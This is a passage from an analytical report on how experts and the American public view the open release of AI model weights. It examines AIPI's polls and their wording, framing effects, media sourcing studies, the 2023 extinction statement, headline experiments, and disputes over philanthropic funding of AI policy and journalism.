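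None of Field's nine statements mentions open release. The closest is "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% accepted. Whether a developer can turn off a closed model depends partly on whether the AI would resist, but a developer can't turn off copies that other people have downloaded, even if the AI is docile. Field was asking about resistance, so the answers don't show what respondents thought about downloaded copies.

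University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024, six months before DeepSeek-R1 came out. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number contacted. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They picked the addresses at random from a longer list, but they call the sample a purposive convenience sample because no complete list of AI researchers exists. The low response rate makes the large total less reassuring. If people with strong opinions were more likely to answer, emailing more researchers would not have corrected the bias.

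Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reported that 54% of the survey's respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. Four in ten said that people should not develop AI as quickly as possible, against 29% who said they should. These answers about speed don't show what respondents thought about openness. Bostrom thought that openness speeds up AI, so someone who agreed with him and wanted slower development would have a reason to oppose it, but a person might equally want the big companies to slow down and publish more.

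O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Concentration of power came to 3.9%, and only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction.

People who oppose open release mainly fear malicious use, while those who support it mainly fear concentrated power. But the figures for these fears, 10.6% and 3.9% respectively, do not measure opposition to and support for openness. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate malicious use with an answer that refers to "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". Armies and corporations can also do harm with closed models, and keeping the weights private would leave a corporation in control of those models.

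The 3% has attracted the most attention. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, one of the researchers, answers "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the survey asked people for their single biggest worry. A researcher who saw a 10% chance of extinction could still have written about fake news, which is already happening.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports another large survey, in which researchers gave probabilities instead. According to Field, about 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats AI researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and the paper acknowledges that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting. The objection to the probabilities is reasonable, but the results of the two surveys are compatible, since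 many people think a risk is real and still worry more about something else.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), UCL's full report of its survey, summarises 13 main findings on subjects from training data to who should be responsible for safety. None is about open release, so they don't settle what the respondents think about publishing weights.

Another, more basic reason to keep the two questions apart comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), a guide to managing the risks of publishing strong models. It covers misuse and accidents but deliberately leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes this danger worse than keeping the model closed. If that is right, someone who mainly fears an AI takeover has no clear reason yet to prefer closed models. The lack of evidence is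 only weakly reassuring, since people have had little chance to observe such a disaster with either kind of model. The framework's taxonomy will include loss of control if evidence appears.

People who fear an AI takeover have also disagreed about open models. Geoffrey Hinton wanted to ban them, while Ryan Greenblatt thought that releasing them would probably do more good than harm for the time being.

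## Polls of the public on open release, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters often ask the public about AI but seldom about open release. Most of the results come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that campaigns for slower AI development. In September 2023 it found that 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and about 30% took neither side. Its later surveys mentioned openness mostly in passing, and the one in June 2026 did not ask about it.

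### AIPI and its aims

Daniel Colson founded AIPI in 2023. That summer, AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) announced its first survey and a plan to advocate "guardrails and oversight" for AI. In a September release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, AIPI argued that politicians have an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies" because most voters want AI to slow down. It planned to use polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and hoped to "shape public opinion" as well as measure it. AI Impacts calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

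AIPI's polls can still be accurate even though it has a cause. YouGov, an established pollster, collected the answers in September 2023. AIPI later moved to other online panels, but YouGov got similar results in 2023 when it repeated a set of AIPI's questions word for word, according to AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). That is good evidence about the sample, but it can't show whether the questions were fairly worded, since both surveys used the same wording.

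### What AIPI asked

AIPI published the result on openness in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online from 2 to 6 September, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The finding was only about powerful models, but the title omits the word "powerful". Someone who wanted companies to keep a future superhuman system private, but did not object to open-sourcing a small model that runs on a laptop, would have been among the 47% and might still have disagreed with the title.

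AIPI did not print the question in its release. In a note, it says it simplified the wording, at "a slight cost of technical precision", because most people would not know what a model's weights are.

The results of another AIPI survey, of 1,053 people on 3 May, include a full version of the question. The document gives no year, but it was most likely 2024, since AIPI began polling in July 2023 and weighted this survey to the 2020 election. Several other questions in the May survey offer the same choices as the September 2023 survey, so AIPI may have worded the openness question the same way both times.

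The poll first described a debate about open source models, "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". In its summary, supporters argue that public access "democratizes AI" and spreads the power and benefits widely instead of leaving them with a few entities. Opponents say the models "are becoming dangerous", that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and that "powerful models must be controlled". Respondents then answered the question "Should we open source powerful AI models?"

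Of those who answered, 15% said yes, 56% said no and 29% said they didn't know.

AIPI gave respondents an argument for each side, which many pollsters don't do. But the argument against open release was about biological weapons, while the argument for it was an abstract point about democracy. Respondents weren't told about practical benefits such as privacy and safety research. They also weren't told that people could already download similar models, so they couldn't judge the marginal risk. The previous question included a warning that terrorists could use powerful American models in "cyber and biological attacks", so many respondents probably already had such attacks in mind.

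The answers are also hard to translate into policy. "We" might mean companies or the country, and a person who said no might have wanted a law or only voluntary restraint by Meta.

Opposition exceeded support by 24 points in September 2023 and by 41 points in the May survey. The public may have become more hostile, but AIPI had also changed its supplier of respondents and possibly its wording. The May survey was also less precise, with a margin of error of 4.9 points, about what a simple random sample of 400 people would give. In that survey, 74% of Republicans were opposed, compared with 48% of Democrats and 48% of independents, although a Republican administration began promoting open models in 2025.

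### How the subject dropped out

AIPI went on polling several times a year. The surveys below show how openness came up in each.

| AIPI survey | Sample | How openness came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1,118 voters | Direct question | 47% opposed, 23% in favour |
| May, probably 2024 | 1,053 people | Direct question with arguments | 56% opposed, 15% in favour |
| June 2024 | 1,040 people | Reported as scepticism about open source | No figure in the press report |
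| July 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people | As a remedy for political bias in AI | 31% of Trump voters agreed |
| September 2024 | 1,018 likely voters in California | As an argument against SB 1047 | 62% supported the bill, 25% opposed it |
| January 2025 | 1,228 people | As an argument against an export ban | 63% supported the ban, 15% opposed it |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | It didn't | None |

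TIME reported the June 2024 survey as an exclusive. It wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, which it described as letting companies release their source code, but it gave neither a percentage nor the question's wording. The article's main finding was that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to being first to build extremely powerful AI. AIPI had defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Few people would support releasing such tools, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of how voters view the release of a model that is mostly useful for writing code.

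Politico got AIPI's July results first and reported them in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024). AIPI asked whether a second Trump administration should put more weight on keeping Americans safe from AI or on staying ahead of China, and respondents chose safety by 15 points. It then asked them to choose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech, a priority of the vice-presidential candidate JD Vance. Respondents favored keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points.

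Robertson took this as a sign that few people share the free speech argument for open-source AI. That may be true, since only 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance that open source would help against political bias. But AIPI had described the free speech option as the less secure one, and someone could want free speech without wanting insecure software. The 43 points therefore measure the appeal of security at least as much as opinions about openness.

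Polls then mentioned open source only as part of a question about exports. In May and again in January 2025, AIPI asked whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. The question cited critics' warnings, including that a ban would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". AIPI (2025) found 63% in favour and 15% against, almost the same as in May.

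Although this result is about export bans, it is arguably the most important one for open release. A company can't publish weights for everyone and keep them out of China, so a strict export ban on powerful models would stop American companies from releasing them openly. Many of the 63% who supported a ban may not have realized it would have this effect.

By June 2026, AIPI had dropped the reference to open source. *AI Toplines* (2026) prints all 35 of its questions, and the closest is about limiting the "sharing of AI software and hardware" with adversary nations. 64% supported such limits and 16% opposed them. These results were almost the same as before, which suggests that few people had paid attention to the reference, although AIPI had also changed other parts of the question.

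AIPI ran the survey on 10 and 11 June, five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The timing may explain why the survey didn't cover open models. Its questions about reviewing models before release probably reflect the Mythos dispute, in which the company controlled access throughout.

### Why many answers may not be settled opinions

Most voters, unlike the specialists who rated a statement about open-sourcing in 2023, don't know what model weights are, and people often answer survey questions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. These people may have guessed from the name what the law would do and reacted to that guess.

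Rethink Priorities, a research organization that surveyed 2,444 American adults about AI in April 2023, warned that the subject was complicated and new to most people, and that questions about it might produce "pseudo-opinions". *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of public opinion research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls survey results "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing".

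In May, 29% of AIPI's respondents said they didn't know. Those who chose a side may still have formed their view in the few seconds after reading the arguments. Pollsters can test for this by asking the same people again later. Nobody seems to have done that for open release, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did it for easier questions. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer.

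The correlation between people's answers in the two interviews was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby. Opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the interviews, but an equal shift in everyone's answers would not have lowered the correlation. Some people became more opposed relative to others, and some became less so. Some had real reasons to change their minds, so not all of this change is instability. Answers about model weights would probably be less stable, because a file of weights is much less concrete than a nearby data centre.

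In the same survey, 24% of adults said they had heard little or nothing about AI, and 21% had not used it in the past month.

### How wording moves the numbers

The clearest test of how wording affects answers concerns a different proposal, a pause in AI development. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months. YouGov began by telling them that "More than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed the letter, quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause. Of those asked, 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

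Rethink Priorities rewrote the question later that month, telling people only that "some" technology leaders had signed and adding that others disagreed. With this wording, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Support fell by 18 points and opposition almost doubled. The wording doesn't account for all of this, because Rethink Priorities also used a different panel and gave people a neutral option. YouGov had tried three other versions in April and found 58% to 61% support. One of them included a short statement of opposition and still got 60%, so adding a counterargument does not always change support much.

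Supporters outnumbered opponents in every version, but their lead dropped from 56 points to 26. A 30-point change would turn AIPI's 2023 result on open-sourcing into a narrow lead for openness, but it would not reverse the 41-point gap in the May survey. This rough comparison suggests that the public's opposition to open-sourcing "powerful" models is probably real, but that its size is unknown.

A supporter of open release could reword AIPI's question without saying anything false. The new version could say that supporters argue hospitals and universities could run AI on their own computers without giving private data to a company, while opponents argue that some people would misuse it. That wording would almost certainly get more than 15% support.

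How a poll describes AI also matters. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of people expected AI to do more good than harm, while an earlier Monmouth University poll found 9%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered different answer options.

Poll answers can depend even more on the alternative offered than on the arguments. In June 2026 AIPI asked people about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than what already exists. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. AIPI reasonably concluded that the 63% were mainly rejecting having no rules.

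Its questions on open-sourcing offered no middle options, such as allowing publication after an independent safety test or allowing it for all but the most dangerous models. Many people who said no, and some who said yes, might have preferred one of these.

Small wording changes between polls also make trends hard to interpret. In January 2025, 52% of AIPI's respondents put keeping powerful models from "America's enemies" ahead of freedom to innovate. The figure was 71% in June 2026, after AIPI added the words "and maintaining America's strategic advantage" to that option. Support may well have grown over those 17 months, but the new wording also made the option more attractive.

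### A question written with an opponent

Criticism of its polls on California's SB 1047 led AIPI to work with Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation. Colson and Ball wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, which surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill.

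The first question included the argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry, "particularly by harming open-source AI", which opponents consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. It also included the opposing argument about the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of those polled, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

Voters favoured the bill by a smaller margin when pollsters gave them more information. After fuller arguments, 54% agreed with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. The split was 48% to 33% when the pollsters named people and organisations on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk as supporters and Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco as opponents. The lead for the bill had fallen from 37 points to 15, even with famous scientists named among its supporters. The names may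 not have caused the drop, because these questions also summarised the arguments differently.

Another question addressed openness more directly. Asked for their main worry, 54% of Californians in 2024 chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes and 31% chose the concentration of power in big technology companies and closed models. In September 2023, AIPI had instead asked American voters to choose between keeping AI from bad actors and "providing benefits of AI to everyone", and they chose the first by 65% to 22%. Concentrated power, which supporters of openness consider their strongest argument, seems to have drawn more support than a general promise of benefits, though the two groups polled may differ.

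The California survey is the fairest of these polls because an opponent helped write it. But it measures how people weigh one fear against another, and it has no question about whether companies should publish model weights.

### Other sponsors and other countries

Polls from supporters of openness are scarce. Earlier in 2024, Ball published *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* on Hyperdimensional, calling it "a quick analysis". The California survey does not show overwhelming support among ordinary voters, since fears about misuse exceeded fears about concentrated power by 23 points.

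On 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced a poll on open source. The headline of its Korean edition, CGTN's *막을 수 없는 오픈소스의 거센 흐름* (2026), calls open source a current that no blockade can stop. The summary blames chip cut-offs and model bans for speeding up the decline of American technological dominance. Because CGTN argues for a conclusion in presenting its poll, it deserves at least as much suspicion as AIPI. The poll is also a rare example from outside the United States, since polls on open release are even harder to find in other countries.

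America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, asked about a related subject. In May 2024, it asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit development. Two-thirds preferred limits. The project was worried about losing to China and found that mentioning this threat "can soften support for restrictions", although rapid development remained a minority position. This makes AIPI's general findings more believable, since a sponsor with the opposite concern also found a majority for caution.

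The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), 81% said the government should have the authority to delay a new AI system's public release if national security experts found it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, and 8% said no. The question covers only cases where experts have already found a serious threat, but people usually disagree about whether there is one. It also doesn't distinguish between selling access to a model and publishing its weights.

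Neutral pollsters have rarely asked about open release. Annenberg's survey has no question on open models. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in late June which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% of adults said China, 12% said the United States and 33% weren't sure. A similar share couldn't answer AIPI's question about open-sourcing. Uncertainty about which country is ahead makes any poll that uses the race with China as an argument harder to interpret.

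### What general worry implies

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

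Other polls from September also found concern about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. According to its headline, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and its summary mentions both optimism about scientific advances and worry about jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

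These results also depend on which answers people could choose. In its May survey, AIPI asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, with no third choice, and 83% said slower. AP-NORC let people say that the pace was about right, and more than a quarter did.

As with the surveys of experts, none of these results measures opposition to open release. Independent safety standards could apply to both open and closed models, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI have little reason to care whether the model that replaces them has open weights.

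Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. Opponents of open release also mainly fear misuse by people, so the public should be fairly receptive to their case.

In June 2026, AIPI found that 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Nobody can guarantee one for a model that people have downloaded. But AIPI did not tell respondents how the switch would work or that it might rule out open release, so the result does not show that all 86% oppose open release.

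Some people distrust technology companies and also oppose open release. In the May survey, 73% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and 56% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, so at least 29% of respondents held both views. They presumably wanted the government to control the most powerful AI, an option that neither side in the July 2026 argument over open weights was fully offering.

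### How campaigners used the results

When AIPI released the 2023 finding, Colson said policymakers should pay "close attention" to the signals voters were sending. He said the public was wary of letting powerful models spread "to anyone who can get their hands on them". The release did not mention the three in ten respondents who had no view.

The exclusives for TIME and Politico brought later findings to a wider audience, with less detail about openness each time. TIME reported that the public might be sceptical but not how many people were, and Robertson wrote that the results might "give pause to open-source acolytes". Someone who read only these articles could easily have thought AIPI had measured opinion on openness more thoroughly than it had.

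The institute has since aimed its polls at particular votes. The California survey came out in the two weeks before Newsom's decision, but he vetoed the bill anyway. AIPI polled 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts and ran a second poll of states for *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), which used the results to argue that voters want lawmakers to act. In June, AIPI (2026) matched a survey of 1,023 likely voters to three bills on AI chip security. Of those voters, 64% wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security required it, and 25% preferred to maximize exports.

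Few legislators, if any, seem to have cited the 2023 poll result on open-sourcing. Campaigners had more use for polls on chips, safety tests and liability, because Congress or state legislatures had bills on those subjects to vote on.

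## Whom reporters quote, and what risk stories do to readers

Few people in the polls knew about model weights directly, so what they knew about open release probably came from the news. Researchers have counted whom AI news stories quote since before GPT-2, and have usually found that company sources dominate. Experiments suggest that headlines about extinction make readers somewhat more worried about it, but don't reliably make them less worried about present harms. Hardly any of this research separates open models from closed ones.

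### Company voices and a few famous academics

*An Industry-Led Debate*, an early study by Brennen, Nielsen and a third colleague for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

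The press release also reported that 33% of articles were based on industry sources. In a later paper, the researchers reported that industry accounted for 33% of unique sources and academics for 17%. These measures differ because one article can quote several people.

That later paper, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), looked at which academics get into the news. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues listed the 150 most cited AI researchers with university email addresses in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched coverage from September 1980 to September 2019 in 34 British and 80 American outlets for each name alongside words related to AI.

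| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions going to the ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Those ten people's share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Researchers with no mentions | 92 | 84 |
| Researchers with industry ties | 20 | 29 |
| Share of mentions going to those with industry ties | 56.6% | 71.9% |

In the researchers' statistical model, citations had no relationship with news mentions, and industry ties were the strongest predictor of mentions. People with such ties received an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as those without them in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, but these estimates are very uncertain. In a simple average per person, those with ties still received about eight times as many mentions in Britain and eleven times as many in the United States.

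Industry ties may not cause the attention. Technology companies have big publicity departments, but they also hire academics who are already well known, so the fame could come first, as Brennen and colleagues acknowledge. The study counted mentions, so a story about a researcher's new job would count as much as a warning from that researcher.

An academic's ties to a company are also a poor guide to their views on open release. Yann LeCun of Meta and Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, took opposite sides.

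### Coverage since ChatGPT

All of that came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a very large increase in coverage afterwards, including at outlets that had paid little attention to AI. A larger share of AI mentions also seemed to fall in sentences containing quotations and comments. The method can't show that ChatGPT caused this, but the results suggest that comments about AI have become a bigger part of AI news.

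Many of those people still work for technology companies. In *Selective Perspectives*, Hanna Barakat found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times's AI coverage worked in commercial technology and only 6% in civil society. The newspaper often presented people in the industry as "experts" and people from universities and nonprofits as "outside experts". The 67% can't be directly compared with the British study's 33% for industry, because the two studies cover different countries and count different things.

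*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found that their tone was generally cautious but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Quoting companies doesn't necessarily make coverage positive, and the tone seems to depend on whether the reporter also quotes other sources.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar result for the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The newspapers were often critical but tended to treat the technology's arrival as inevitable. That assumption may leave readers thinking that nobody decides whether to publish a model, though it favours neither side of the debate over openness.

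Existential risk takes up less of the news than critics of "doomerism" tend to suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, found existential risks in 6.7% of its North American sample and 9.0% of its European sample. In the North American sample, 50.9% covered societal risks and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, though the categories overlap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries and found that coverage of every risk category except privacy and security varied between them. It also found differences between left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets, so a claim about how "the press" covers AI risk may hold only for one country or one kind of outlet.

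These counts show how common a subject is, but not how much attention it gets. A long interview with Hinton and a paragraph in the business pages each count as one article. The counts also don't isolate the effect of the one-sentence statement that hundreds of experts signed in May 2023, the event critics most often blame for the alarm.

### The extinction statement, and how a quotation spreads

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

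The statement was very well designed for publicity. Reporters could print the whole text, the signatories' names gave it authority, and the comparison with nuclear war supplied the headline. Unlike the letter calling for a pause two months earlier, it asked for no particular policy, so people could sign it whether they favoured or opposed open release. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) rate it the most successful message about extinction at winning media attention.

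Politicians took up the subject quickly. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on how the public discusses risk, notes that existential risk also came up in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. But the statement can't have prompted all of this, because Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it appeared.

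Brennen and colleagues' 2019 interviews with British technology journalists help explain how a few people's words can reach so many readers. Stories often start with an email, and one journalist estimated getting at least one a day that mentioned AI. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. An open letter works much like a press release, since it already includes a quotation and the names of experts.

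A reporter on a deadline needs someone to comment, and a new source might be dull or unavailable. One journalist said that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", reporters tend to stick with that person for too long. Other outlets then pick up the story. A tabloid reporter said that rewriting articles around quotations someone else had gathered was "basically bridging the line with stealing". One interview can therefore produce several articles, and a reader who sees the same scientist in all of them may think many reporters independently sought out the same authority.

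Short comparisons lose the least in this process. Hinton's remark about buying nuclear weapons at Radio Shack needs no explanation and loses nothing when another outlet copies it. The marginal risk framework takes six steps to explain, and its conclusion depends on the model being assessed. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that books about superintelligence have "wonderful stories" that make it easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

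The same comparisons can put readers off. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the reasons members of the public gave for rejecting the extinction statement. Some objected to ranking AI with war and pandemics, which one person called "a much bigger issue to the every day person than AI". The analysis notes that these people might still support action to reduce the risk.

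Other critics thought the statement had drawn too much attention to extinction. Within weeks, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post published an article about how elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The *Nature* editorial relied partly on the testable claim that talk of extinction makes people less concerned about present harms.

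### Do extinction headlines distract readers?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three groups' headlines would differ only in subject.

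Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

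| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
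| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem slightly more plausible, raising ratings by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, whereas we would have expected them to fall if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

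The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the drop did not appear again. Chance is a plausible explanation, especially since they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

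There is fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or deepfakes a few minutes later. But this addresses only part of *Nature*'s concern. Participants could rate every harm highly, while parliamentary committees and newspapers have a limited number of hearings and reporters. An experiment on readers can't show whether attention to extinction left committees and newspapers with less time for other subjects.

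Participants also rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. This raises doubt about the ratings, because taken literally they would mean that human extinction matters about as much as biased software. Participants probably had not pictured extinction in detail, or were using the scale loosely.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

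If experts shape opinion through the press, a warning should have more effect when it comes from an expert. The best test would give two groups the same text, attributed to a famous scientist for one group and to an unknown person for the other. The available studies on existential risk come close to this but also vary more than the source.

In the survey of 111 AI experts, Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts. The texts came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the magazine WIRED, whose article mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Because the texts also differed in argument and style, a difference between the groups wouldn't show that the speaker's reputation caused it. Only about 28 participants read each text.

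A live speaker can change an audience's views substantially, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that consisted of a talk by Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligent AI, and a conversation afterward. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their minds more.

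That is a much larger shift than the headlines produced, but the people at the talk had chosen to come and already put the risk at 50%. They also answered at the event, where people may agree with a persuasive speaker but change their minds a week later. A before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of Soares's expertise from that of spending an evening on the subject.

People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They report that people become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have practical reasons to get the answer right, but they also produce campaign messages and stand to benefit from a finding that campaigns need better ones.

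No published experiment seems to have described the same model to some readers as open and to others as closed. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could tell both groups that a model is good at finding security holes, then tell one group that anyone can download it and the other that the company can cut off abusers. That would show whether openness itself worries people, which is unclear from AIPI's polls.

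### The argument over who pays

Since 2023, critics have accused philanthropists of buying influence for the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their main target is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, a foundation that manages the giving of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon argued that the network was pushing "AI apocalypse" up the agenda, possibly at the expense of other problems and to the benefit of leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in Fortune, described the influence as covert.

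The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed many of the fellows, replied that its programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight still called the arrangement a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Stretton described the fellows as the AI industry's people in Congress, whereas the industry's allies usually complain that the same network opposes them. Both complaints have some basis, because the foundation has ties to Anthropic and also funds people who want stricter rules for AI companies.

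The reports show that the money paid for staff, which is a form of access, but not that it changed the policy on open models. In July 2024, the Biden administration's NTIA did not recommend restricting open weights, so any funders who hoped for restrictions did not get them.

The dispute reached newsrooms in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC about who paid the reporter. The reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, which the NBC story mentioned, was one of Tarbell's funders. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

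Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have all had Tarbell fellows. Open Philanthropy recorded a $575,000 grant to Training for Good, which ran the fellowship at the time. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* reproduces a later version of the record, updated in February 2025, which puts the grant at $999,000. The foundation listed the grant under its work on reducing global catastrophic risks, so it clearly hoped the journalism would help reduce them.

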